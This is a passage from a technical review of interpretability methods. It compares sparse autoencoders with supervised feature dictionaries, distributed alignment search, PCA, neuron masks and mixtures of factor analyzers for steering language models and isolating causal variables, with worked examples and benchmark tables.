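The last result is the most damaging, because meaningful latents should generalize well to new conditions. In some cases the probes relied on irrelevant latents. For example, when the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the eight latents that best separated the classes included one whose description mentions scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on altered prompts by 0.024.

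SAE probes found mislabelled and misleading datasets, but simple methods without an SAE found similar problems. Kantamneni and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs helped, but point out that each success concerns a single example. In one case, removing latents was the best way to stop a model from writing regular expressions when labelled examples were scarce.

A weak probe doesn't prove that a dictionary is useless for localization, since reading a variable and changing it are different tasks.

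### Choosing better latents

Much of the defence of SAEs since then has concerned how to select latents. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish latents that respond to a concept from latents that make the model produce it. For each latent, they find the tokens that its dictionary vector would make more likely if it were passed directly to the model's output layer. The latent's input score measures how well these tokens match the text that activates it, and its output score measures how well they match what the model writes when the latent's activation is increased.

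Latents with high output scores steer much better than those with high input scores, which are fairly ineffective even when they look relevant to the concept. This may explain the *AxBench* result, where choosing a latent by its activations improved detection but not steering. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 models and steered with one latent at a time.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also finds that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the most effective for steering. A dictionary often splits one concept across several latents, so the paper uses a supervised linear probe to select further latents from the unsupervised dictionary, choosing those that resemble the probe's direction. It finds that these tend to steer about equally well.

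The strongest recent result in favour of SAEs comes from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), which replaced the machine-written descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A latent gets the tag "baseball" if it is active on a large share of the words in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. Jørgensen and Hansen dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches for each site. When they steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents, the *AxBench* score for several sites was about as high as the one Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but still lower than the score for prompting.

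Jørgensen and Hansen present choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as an improvement over *AxBench*. But Wu and colleagues say they also chose the strength separately for each concept in *AxBench*, so this probably explains little of the gain. Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made only a modest difference, although Arad and colleagues found it very important. Perhaps the strict matching to tags already excludes most latents that don't affect the output.

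The comparison with LoRA is indirect, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from *AxBench*, which uses other concepts and layers, instead of training LoRA on their own tags. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the Neuronpedia descriptions, which suggests that the tags are easier to steer towards. LoRA and difference in means might also have scored higher on the tags.

Their procedure also chooses the concept and the latent together and keeps only the best-matching pairs. It shows that a dictionary contains some latents with accurate labels and predictable effects. But a researcher who wants to locate a particular variable, such as a city's continent, has to use whatever latents the dictionary has for it.

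## Supervised feature dictionaries as a yardstick for sparse autoencoders

A low SAE score may mean that training failed to find the right latents, or that no sparse dictionary describes the hidden vectors well. DAS can't distinguish between these explanations, because finding a suitable subspace doesn't show that a few entries from a fixed dictionary can reconstruct each vector.

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compare SAEs with a supervised feature dictionary built from labels. The dictionary has one vector for each value of each known attribute. If the dictionary works, a sparse description exists, and an SAE that does worse at the same place in the model has not captured it.

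### One sentence and three attributes

The task is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which MIB also includes. Three attributes describe a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary":

- The indirect object is the name that appears once, here Mary.
- The subject is the name that appears twice, here John.
- The order is whether the indirect object comes first or second among the two names at the start, here first.

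Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others pass its identity and position to the end of the sentence. "Name mover" heads then avoid that name and copy the other one. Makelov and colleagues therefore knew roughly which heads should hold which attribute. They studied the vectors inside these heads, each only 64 numbers long, instead of the residual stream.

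They model each of these vectors as the average over all prompts plus one vector per attribute. For the example sentence,

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{S}=\text{John}} + u_{\text{order}=\text{first}}.$$

To change the indirect object to Mike, they subtract one vector and add another:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mike}}.$$

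Like an SAE swap with the reconstruction error added back, this edit keeps whatever the dictionary fails to describe.

The prompts use 216 names, so a dictionary for one location needs 434 vectors, one for each name in each role and two for the order. The location has 64 dimensions, so at most 64 of these vectors could be perpendicular to each other. The 216 vectors for the indirect object may well span all 64 dimensions, and then the only subspace that contains them all is the entire space. Swapping that subspace would also change the subject and the order, whereas the dictionary can still change the indirect object alone.

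### Fitting the vectors

The simpler way to fit the dictionary is with class means. The vector for "Mary" as indirect object is the average over all prompts where Mary is the indirect object, minus the average over all prompts. Suppose there are two possible indirect objects, two orders, and a head that stores two numbers:

| Indirect object | Order | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | First | (7, 4) |
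| Mary | Second | (5, 2) |
| Anna | First | (3, 4) |
| Anna | Second | (1, 2) |

If the four kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall average is (4, 3). The average for Mary is (6, 3), so her vector is (2, 0), and Anna's is (−2, 0). The vectors for the two orders are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). To change Mary to Anna in the first row, we subtract (2, 0) and add (−2, 0). The result is (3, 4), which is the activation for Anna in the same order.

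Class means give inaccurate vectors when the attributes are correlated. Suppose Mary comes first in three quarters of her prompts and Anna in one quarter of hers. The overall average is still (4, 3), but Mary's average is now (6.5, 3.5), so her vector becomes (2.5, 0.5) and Anna's (−2.5, −0.5). Each name's vector now includes part of the effect of order. The same edit now gives (2, 3), which has the right name but an order halfway between first and second.

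Least squares avoids this by fitting all the vectors together. With $v_i(k)$ for the value of attribute *i* in prompt *k*, it minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \Big\lVert (a_k - \bar{a}) - \sum_i u_{i,\,v_i(k)} \Big\rVert^2.$$

In the example, it recovers (2, 0) and (1, 1) even from the correlated prompts. Makelov and colleagues generally recommend least squares, but they use class means for IOI because the three attributes vary independently in their data.

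Neither method runs the rest of the model during fitting, so both can pick up information that the model never uses, as linear probes can. With enough data, the class means for an attribute are zero exactly when a linear probe can't predict the attribute better than a constant guess.

### Reconstruction, editing and interpretation

Makelov and colleagues score a dictionary in three ways. They usually measure the model's behaviour by the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the indirect object minus that of the subject. It averages about 3.3 on these prompts.

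The first test concerns the reconstruction $\hat{a}$ as a whole. To see whether it is sufficient for the task, they replace *a* with $\hat{a}$ and measure how much of the logit difference remains. To see whether it is necessary, they remove it and keep only the average and the reconstruction error, $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$. If the error contains nothing relevant, the model should do as badly as with the average alone. With LD for the average logit difference, the score is

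$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{average only}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{average and error}}|}{|\mathrm{LD}_{\text{average only}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{original}}|}.$$

Suppose the logit difference falls from 3.3 to 0.3 with the average alone, but only to 0.9 when the error is kept. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8, so the error still contains some information about the names.

The second test, sparse controllability, measures whether changing a few dictionary entries is enough to change one attribute:

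1. Take a base prompt and a counterfactual prompt that differs from it only in that attribute.
2. Choose at most *k* entries to remove from the base vector or add from the counterfactual one, so that the result is as close as possible to the counterfactual vector. (Finding the best choice is intractable in general, so they pick entries greedily.)
3. Apply such edits to a group of heads with the same role, and compare the model's next token with the one it produces when the complete counterfactual vectors replace the originals.

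Swapping everything works perfectly here by definition, because the two prompts differ in nothing else. The test therefore penalizes entangled entries by counting the changes and measuring how much of the reconstruction the removed entries account for. It is also more lenient than a DBM mask, because it allows different latents for each prompt, while a mask has to use the same ones for all of them.

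The third test checks whether latents have a simple meaning, such as "the indirect object is Mary". It scores each latent by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of prompts activating the latent that have the property) and recall (the share of prompts with the property that activate the latent). Makelov and colleagues also allow combinations, such as a name together with its position or a set of up to ten names. They then remove or edit the interpretable latents to check whether the model's answer changes as expected from the latents' meanings.

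### The first results and a correction

The table compares the dictionaries in the 2024 version of the paper. The SAEs are of the original ReLU design.

| Dictionary | Training data | Entries per location | Active entries per vector | Changing an attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 20,000 labelled IOI prompts | 434 | 3 | Over 80% agreement after replacing one entry |
| Task SAE | 20,000 IOI prompts | 1,024 | Mostly under 25 | Possible for the order and slightly for the indirect object, with up to 6 changes |
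| General-text SAE | 250 million vectors from web pages | 8,192 | Mostly 2 to 12 | Often needs 32 changes or more |

The 80% figure applies to the indirect object and the order. For the subject, the unedited model already agrees with the full swap on most prompts, so the test provides little information about any dictionary. The ranking was the same for reconstructions. The supervised dictionary preserved the behaviour well, the task SAEs did significantly worse, and the general-text SAEs did worse still.

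The supervised vectors also explain where one name mover head attends. An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and attends most where their dot product is large. If both are sums of attribute vectors, the dot product splits into one term for each pair. In this head, nearly all the terms are close to zero except those that pair an attribute with itself. The terms for the indirect object and the subject are both negative, which reduces attention to both names, so their order has to determine which one gets more. This detail was new, which is some evidence that the attributes match the model's computation.

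As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on IOI prompts with dictionary vectors fixed at random directions. These did much worse at editing than ordinary task SAEs, but about as well as the general-text SAEs. Many latents in the general-text SAEs had clear meanings. One was active when the indirect object began with "E" and, on web text, just before words beginning with "E". Latents can evidently be easy to interpret without being efficient for changing an attribute.

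Tuning partly explains the task SAEs' low scores. In *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) called their earlier choice of SAEs unfair and searched more carefully. They also tried gated SAEs, which compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly. When they allowed only two changes, as in a supervised edit, gated SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary, while ReLU SAEs lagged well behind. Top-k SAEs with only three active latents, one for each attribute, generally did better than the gated SAEs. In the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) conclude that the newer designs are competitive with supervised vectors.

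This correction applies to SAEs trained on IOI prompts, where little varies except the names, their order and a few objects and places. Makelov and colleagues also used knowledge of the task to choose the SAEs. For the gated and ReLU designs, they trained 56 candidates per location and kept the one whose edits came closest to the counterfactual vectors. For the top-k design, they set the number of active latents to the known number of attributes. The results show that SAE training can find a good dictionary under these conditions, but not whether an SAE trained on general text can.

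### A stronger attribute hides a weaker one

The original experiments also showed two ways an SAE can miss an attribute. Makelov and colleagues call the first occlusion. The queries of the name mover head described above contain both the indirect object and the subject, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on these queries often had a latent for nearly every indirect object, but never for more than 22 of the 216 subjects.

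Makelov and colleagues tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 latents, a hundredfold range of sparsity penalties, and 100,000 prompts, which is more than the number of possible combinations of names and order, but none of this helped. Only the length of the vectors seemed to matter. In the supervised dictionary, the vectors for indirect objects are slightly longer than those for subjects, so leaving them out increases an SAE's reconstruction error more. As Makelov and colleagues subtracted more of the indirect object's vector from the queries, SAEs found fewer latents for indirect objects and more for subjects. Artificial data with random vectors of similar lengths gave a similar result, although the effect disappeared when they accepted latents with lower F1 scores.

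Without the supervised dictionary, a researcher looking for the subject here might conclude from the missing latents that the head doesn't store it.

### One attribute becomes many latents

The second failure, over-splitting, affects the order. The order has only two values, but in the same head, task SAEs typically divided it among ten or more latents. Each latent was active on a small set of prompts with the same order. These sets mostly didn't overlap and had no obvious meaning. SAEs trained from different starting points or on different prompts found similar latents more often than they would by chance, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation.

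An artificial example shows that splitting can lower the training loss. Makelov and colleagues generated points in 100 dimensions, half of them scattered around one centre and half around another. An SAE with 1,000 latents in suitably random directions reached a lower loss than an SAE with one latent for each centre, at every sparsity penalty they tried, even though the two latents would be enough to describe the data to a human reader. They estimated the loss for unlimited data, so more points wouldn't reverse the result.

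Over-splitting does little harm in the sparse controllability test because only a few of the latents are active on any one prompt, and the test allows choosing just those. A fixed mask would have to include all the latents, active or not.

### Larger models without a known circuit

Few tasks other than IOI come with a list of the relevant heads. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *SAGE*, automated the parts of the method that depend on such knowledge:

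1. For each attribute, they take 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. They use gradients to estimate how much each connection between attention heads contributes to the change in the logit difference, and keep the most important connections.
2. They fit a supervised dictionary to the outputs of the heads where these connections start. They also fit a weight for each vector on each prompt, since an attribute need not be simply on or off.
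3. They take an SAE trained on the residual stream and select the active latents that point in a similar direction to a head's output. They then use least squares to rebuild the output from these latents.

The last step lets researchers test public SAEs without training a separate one for every head. However, it replaces the latents' activations with newly fitted ones, so it tests the dictionary's directions more than its encoder.

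On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 on sufficiency and necessity, and over 90% of its edits had the intended result. Two public SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents did worse. With these SAEs, even 16 changes had no significant effect on the model's answer when the edit targeted the subject or the order of the names.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested Pythia-70M, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B on an induction task, in which the model has to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the prompt. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on both reconstruction measures in all three models, and over 80% of their edits succeeded. The SAEs came closest to the supervised dictionaries at one group of heads in Gemma, where edits with 16 changes succeeded on 40% to 50% of prompts. With two changes, edits succeeded on 25%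 of prompts using the Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, and on roughly 5% using the one with about 16,000.

These results make it unlikely that the missing dictionary is the problem in larger models, at least for simple tasks about names. Gemma Scope uses the modern JumpReLU rule, so a newer design alone doesn't close the gap when the training data is general text. Venhoff and colleagues did not test DAS or PCA features and suggest adding them in future work.

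### Synthetic data with a known dictionary

A supervised dictionary only approximates whatever a real model represents. Researchers can remove this uncertainty by generating vectors from a dictionary they wrote themselves. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) does this by adding up known directions in 768-dimensional space. About 34 of the 16,384 directions are active at a time. Some directions are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many can be active only if a broader one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

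Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, matched each latent to the direction it resembled most, and measured how well it detected that direction. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common directions. The vectors are sums of linear directions by construction, so a failure of the linear representation hypothesis can't explain the gap. But the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as there were directions, which encourages them to mix several directions in one latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately, because they assume that real models also have more concepts than any SAE has latents.

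As in *SAEBench*, good reconstruction did not guarantee good latents. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain what the previous ones left over, had the best reconstructions but poor latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstructions improved while their latents got worse.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a much larger failure on data with 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, 20 of them active at a time. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and sparsity. Three of the four designs, including Matryoshka, explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, while the top-k design recovered nearly all of them in one version of the data. The two benchmarks' results for Matryoshka SAEs differ, probably because this data is far more crowded, with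 one active direction for every 5 dimensions compared with one for every 23 in SynthSAEBench. Since nobody knows how crowded a real model's vectors are, neither result gives a reliable estimate of how much an SAE recovers from a language model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests SAEs on real activations against versions with random directions or random activation patterns. It reports that the random versions nearly match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and probing (0.69 against 0.72), and match them on causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Sparse controllability on IOI did separate trained task SAEs from random ones, which is a point in favour of that metric.

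Researchers can also use known directions to check other benchmarks. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses SynthSAEBench to examine whether scores such as TPP and SCR rise when an SAE recovers more of the true dictionary. The same check is impossible for RAVEL or MIB, whose scores depend on a language model's answers. No later layers use the synthetic vectors, so researchers can test whether an SAE finds a direction but not whether swapping it changes an answer.

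### The attributes and the sum are both assumptions

A supervised dictionary is only a good yardstick if its attributes suit the model. Makelov and colleagues also tried describing each IOI prompt by its first, second and third name. These labels contain the same information as the indirect object, the subject and their order, but the reconstructions were poor. The model's vectors are close to a sum of terms for the indirect object, subject and order, but far from a sum of terms for the three names by position.

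More than one set of attributes can give a good fit. When Makelov and colleagues used a separate vector for each combination of name and order, the reconstructions were almost the same as those from separate name and order vectors. The new vectors behaved like the old name vectors with half of the order vector added to each. An SAE might likewise learn latents for small overlapping groups of names, which could be useful for editing but would match none of the supervised vectors. The sparse controllability test therefore doesn't depend on what the latents mean.

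The sum can fail completely. Suppose a head stores 1 if Mary comes first or Anna comes second, and 0 otherwise. If all four combinations are equally common, the average is 0.5 for each name and for each order, the same as the overall average. The class-mean and least-squares vectors are therefore all zero, even though the head stores information about the prompt. The weights in SAGE don't help, since they only rescale the vectors. Giving each combination its own vector would work, but with many attributes this leads to one vector per prompt, and nobody could use that dictionary to change one attribute at a time.

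The city attributes in RAVEL would pose another problem, because a city's country determines its continent. We could add any vector to the one for Europe and subtract the same vector from the one for every European country without changing any reconstruction. Least squares therefore can't determine the vector for Europe, and an edit that moves Paris to Asia while keeping it in France would depend on an arbitrary choice.

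## Why learned subspaces beat sparse dictionaries on known variables

DAS outscores SAEs on most variables for which researchers have tried both. But the two methods differ in their training objective, their training data and the kinds of feature they can find, so the scores alone don't explain the gap. (DAS may also owe part of its lead to overfitting, which needs separate controls.)

Mueller and colleagues find the result unsurprising, because DAS is the only method in their comparison that uses the causal model to build its coordinates. They treat its scores as a target for unsupervised methods. Their explanation is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't identify what unsupervised methods get wrong.

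### Explaining the variance and losing the variable

Suppose a hidden vector is *h* = (3*n*, *v*), where *n* and *v* are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The model's answer depends only on *v*. The first coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1, so keeping only the first explains 90% of the variance but loses *v*.

Swapping the first coordinate never changes the answer, so DAS learns to swap only the second. If the base vector is (3, 1) and the counterfactual vector is (−3, −1), the result is (3, −1), which has the new *v* and the old *n*.

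PCA also works here if we keep all the components, because the second component is *v* and a mask trained on interventions can select it. An unsupervised objective therefore does harm only if the method has to leave something out or combines variables that should stay separate.

An SAE can do either. With only two latents, one for *n* = 1 and one for *n* = −1, it explains 90% of the variance and ignores *v*. With four latents it has enough room for both variables, but the L1 penalty still favours the wrong dictionary. Compare two possibilities, with a penalty of λ = 1:

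| Dictionary | Activations on each input | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for *n* = 1, *n* = −1, *v* = 1 and *v* = −1 | 2.5 and 0.5 | 3.5 |
| One latent for each combination of *n* and *v* | 2.66 | 2.9 |

The second dictionary has a lower loss and fewer active latents, but we can't change *v* alone by swapping any selection of its latents. It has a latent for the vector we want, (3, −1), but that latent is inactive on both prompts. Swapping all the latents would change both *v* and *n*.

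A real SAE could not give every combination its own latent, since 20 two-valued variables have over a million combinations. It could still merge small groups of variables that matter to the researcher. We would also expect an objective that rewards reconstruction to produce the occlusion found in the indirect object task, where a stronger attribute hid a weaker one.

### What activations alone cannot determine

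Even a method that leaves nothing out may be unable to tell which variables are the right ones. Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_d)$ be two or more independent variables with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* from the set of possible values onto itself such that

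$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for almost every } u \text{ and all } i, j, \qquad P(f(z) \leq u) = P(z \leq u) \;\text{ for all } u.$$

The first condition means that each new variable depends on all the old ones. The second means that the new variables have the same distribution as the old ones. For any process that generates data from *z*, another process could generate the same data from *f*(*z*), so no method that uses only the data can tell the two apart without further assumptions.

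The toy network, for example, has *c* + *l* in one neuron and *c* − *l* in the other. If *c* and *l* are independent standard normal variables, the two neurons divided by √2 are too, so the activations alone don't indicate whether the network represents a continent and a language or two mixtures of them. DAS can distinguish these cases because it also uses how the answers change when it intervenes on the activations.

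The theorem doesn't imply that SAEs must fail, because it assumes that the variables have a density, whereas an SAE assumes that its latents are exactly zero on most inputs. If *c* and *l* were usually zero and rarely active together, most hidden vectors would lie along (1, 1) or (1, −1), and an SAE could find those directions. Sparsity is the kind of further assumption the theorem shows is needed, but it helps only if the model's variables are sparse, and even then it may not be enough.

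### Sparse autoencoders that give the same answer twice

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, study a more modest goal than finding the true variables. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. If two SAEs disagree about a model's concepts, at least one is wrong, but agreement doesn't show that either is right.

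They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. For some dictionaries, any continuous encoder that uses every latent has a rival that reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs. We can see how this might happen in the toy network, where Paris has the hidden vector (3, 1). If the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), there are at least two exact descriptions with two active latents:

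$$(3, 1) = 2\,(1, 1) + 1\,(1, -1) = 3\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 1).$$

The first dictionary has a latent for the continent, while the second just has one latent for each neuron. Reconstruction error and the number of active latents give no reason to prefer either dictionary.

Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. If the reconstruction error is low, the latents active on any two inputs have nearly perpendicular dictionary vectors, and latents occur in varied enough combinations, then both the dictionary and the activations are nearly identifiable. They change the usual top-k SAE in three ways to get closer to these conditions:

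- AbsTopK keeps the *k* activations with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent opposite concepts by its sign.
- iSAE also penalizes dictionary vectors that overlap when their latents are likely to be active together.
- iSAE-ME also replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines the activations over five steps.

On synthetic data with independent random directions, these changes raised the overlap between the latents that two training runs activate from 0.113 to 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement. On activations from Pythia-160M, the results were mixed. SCR and TPP are the two *SAEBench* tests that set latents to zero, and higher scores are better:

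| SAE | Reconstruction error | Overlap of active latents | Similarity of dictionaries | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.813 | 0.381 | 0.043 |
| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.873 | 0.330 | 0.031 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.858 | 0.348 | 0.043 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.797 | 0.293 | 0.044 |

AbsTopK is the most stable but has the lowest TPP score, and iSAE-ME reconstructs best but has the lowest SCR score, so neither stability nor reconstruction predicts how well these SAEs separate concepts. Nelson and colleagues suggest that SCR may give higher scores to the ordinary TopK design because a zero in that design clearly means a concept is absent. The experiments don't test swapping a causal variable, so we don't know whether a more stable SAE would do better on RAVEL or MIB.

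### Reconstruction error explains only part of the gap

An SAE's reconstruction error can spoil a swap by keeping some of the base value or discarding other information. If this were the main problem, SAEs with small errors would perform nearly as well as DAS, and featurizers with no error would outperform SAEs.

Better reconstruction does not consistently lead to better localization. In Chaudhary and Geiger's tests on GPT-2 small, the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction did little harm to the model's answers, but the SAE fell far short of DAS. Principal components reconstruct the activation vector exactly, but on MIB their scores averaged across layers are usually lower than those of SAEs.

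Reconstruction error helps explain why some SAEs, such as the other public ones for GPT-2, do worse than plain neurons. Adding the error back had a small effect in *SAEBench*, which suggests that reconstruction error matters less for better SAEs.

### One variable in many latents

An SAE may also represent a variable accurately but divide it among many latents. In the simplest case, called splitting, several narrow latents share a concept that the researcher treats as one. A variable with many values can be split in many ways. For example, the SAE might learn one latent for each country and others for particular groups of French or Japanese cities.

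A mask over a sparse dictionary has to include every latent that encodes the variable. Suppose each country has one latent, and the mask includes each latent with an independent probability of 80%. Changing France to Japan requires both countries' latents, so the mask allows a complete swap for only 64% of pairs on average. If it includes only Japan's latent, the new vector represents both countries, and if it includes only France's, the vector represents neither. DAS can instead learn one subspace that contains all the country vectors, if the subspace has enough dimensions, and every training pair helps to fit it.

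Absorption causes a different problem. If the latent for Asia doesn't activate on Indian cities, swapping the continent latents from Delhi into Paris removes Europe without adding Asia. Including the latent for India fixes the continent but also changes the country, so a researcher has to accept either a lower Cause score or a lower Iso score.

If splitting were the main cause, DAS should have its largest lead on the country, which has far more values than the continent. The best-layer scores on MIB don't show this. However, DAS also does poorly on the country, which leaves less room for a gap. Since a swap that does nothing scores about 50%, we can instead ask how much of DAS's improvement over 50% the SAE achieves:

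| Attribute | Lead of DAS over the SAE: Gemma, Llama | Share of DAS's improvement that the SAE achieves: Gemma, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 13, 11 points | 63%, 67% |
| Country | 11, 7 points | 35%, 50% |
| Language | 11, 13 points | 45%, 35% |

By this measure, SAEs do relatively worse on the two attributes with more values, as we would expect from splitting. But there are only three attributes, and they differ in other ways. For example, country and language are harder to separate from each other with any method.

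The over-splitting of name order in the indirect object task is more direct evidence that splitting occurs, but it doesn't show how much splitting lowers scores.

### General text and task data

The SAEs in Gemma Scope and Llama Scope learned their dictionaries from general text, in which prompts about a city's continent are rare, while DAS trains on the task itself. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and most of them must represent other subjects, so it might do better if it also trained on task data.

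The strongest evidence is the success of SAEs trained on indirect object prompts, but that task is unusually simple and the researchers already knew its attributes.

Task data alone isn't enough. Huang and colleagues trained their RAVEL dictionaries on sentences about the same kinds of entity, and the dictionaries still did badly, though a better design than ReLU might succeed on the same sentences. PCA on MIB also uses task data and still trails DAS.

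### Fixed directions and the strength of plain neurons

An SAE's dictionary vectors are fixed after training, so a mask can only include or exclude them. DAS can rotate its subspace towards whatever directions control the answer. A mask over neurons can't rotate either, so DAS's lead over neurons is good evidence that rotation helps. Mueller and colleagues conclude that directions that don't line up with individual neurons are generally better units of analysis.

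This doesn't explain why SAEs do worse than neurons, whose directions are also fixed and weren't chosen to match concepts. But neurons preserve the whole vector, and a mask over them is easier to learn. Any benefit from an SAE's choice of directions has to outweigh these advantages, and on MIB it usually doesn't.

Some neurons may also be better aligned with the model's computation than researchers assumed. An MLP expands the hidden vector into a longer list of activations, applies a non-linear function to each one separately, and projects the result back to the original size. Because of this function, rotating the activations would change what the network computes, which favors using them individually. The MLP's output has no such preferred axes.

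Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared these activations with SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each choice of units, they:

1. estimated from 300 pairs of sentences how much each unit affects the preference for the right verb,
2. kept the units with the largest effects and replaced all others with their average activations,
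3. measured on 40 new pairs how much of the preference remained, and how much was left when they replaced the important units instead.

About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and replacing them removed nearly all of it. Circuits made from SAE latents needed about as many units. The advantage of SAEs in earlier work came partly from comparing them with the MLP's outputs instead of its activations. Circuits made from the outputs needed about 100 times as many units as circuits made from the activations. The rest of the advantage came from how researchers estimated each unit's effect. With the older method, integrated gradients, circuits still needed somewhat more neurons than latents, but with a newer one, RelP, the difference disappeared.

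Arora and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the chat version of the model might first identify the state as Texas. They selected 23 neurons and sorted them into six groups by meaning. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. In most of 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

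These results don't directly explain the neuron scores on MIB, where the masks cover coordinates of the residual stream instead of activations inside the MLPs. Finding the units a behaviour depends on is also easier than isolating a variable, because the verb test doesn't penalize a neuron for carrying other information. But the results weaken the assumption that researchers need a learned dictionary to get sparse and meaningful units.

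### Regions instead of directions

Perhaps a dictionary of separate directions is the wrong shape for many concepts. *From Directions to Regions* tests this idea with a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA), which learns without labels, as an SAE does, but divides the hidden vectors into regions. Each region *k* has a centre $\mu_k$ and a small set of local directions, the columns of $W_k$. The model of a hidden vector in that region is

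$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon,$$

where *z* gives the position along the local directions and ε is noise. Training adjusts the centres, directions and noise to make the observed vectors as probable as possible. In the example with *h* = (3*n*, *v*), an MFA could use two regions centred on (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with the local direction (0, 1). The region would then encode *n*, and the position within it would encode *v*.

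As with DAS, only the subspace has a definite meaning, not the individual columns of $W_k$.

To find a causal variable, the paper first assigns each vector to its most probable region. It then trains a DBM mask over the region's identity and the local coordinates, much as Mueller and colleagues do for SAE latents. The table gives best-layer accuracy on MIB, with the answer position as the variable for the multiple-choice task (MCQA):

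| Variable and model | PCA | SAE | MFA | DBM, neurons | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Language, Gemma | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Country, Gemma | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| MCQA, Gemma | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Continent, Llama | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Language, Llama | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
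| Country, Llama | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| MCQA, Llama | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The MFA beats the SAE in all eight rows and the mask over neurons in five. It scores within two points of DAS on all three city attributes in Llama and slightly above DAS on the continent in both models. But DAS leads on MCQA by 12 points in Gemma and 21 in Llama.

An unsupervised featurizer can get close to DAS on some variables, so building the coordinates without supervision isn't always a decisive disadvantage. Its narrow wins over DAS are less secure, because the paper tries several numbers of regions and local directions and reports the best combination on the validation split. The paper's baseline scores also differ a little from those of Mueller and colleagues. They report 83% for DAS on the continent variable in Llama, which would put DAS ahead.

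It is harder to tell whether regions explain the improvement over SAEs. The MFAs in this test were trained on the benchmark's own training prompts, whereas the SAEs were trained on general text. The MFAs were also much smaller. For cities, they had at most 50 regions with 20 local directions each, or 1,050 dictionary vectors, compared with tens of thousands of latents in Llama Scope. With a small dictionary trained on relevant prompts, a variable has less room to split across vectors, and there are fewer mask gates to learn.

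Better reconstruction probably doesn't explain the MFAs' advantage over SAEs. The paper's larger MFAs, trained on general text, reconstructed activations less accurately with about 8,000 regions than public SAEs did in three of the four layers tested. This evidence is indirect because the MFAs in the table are different ones.

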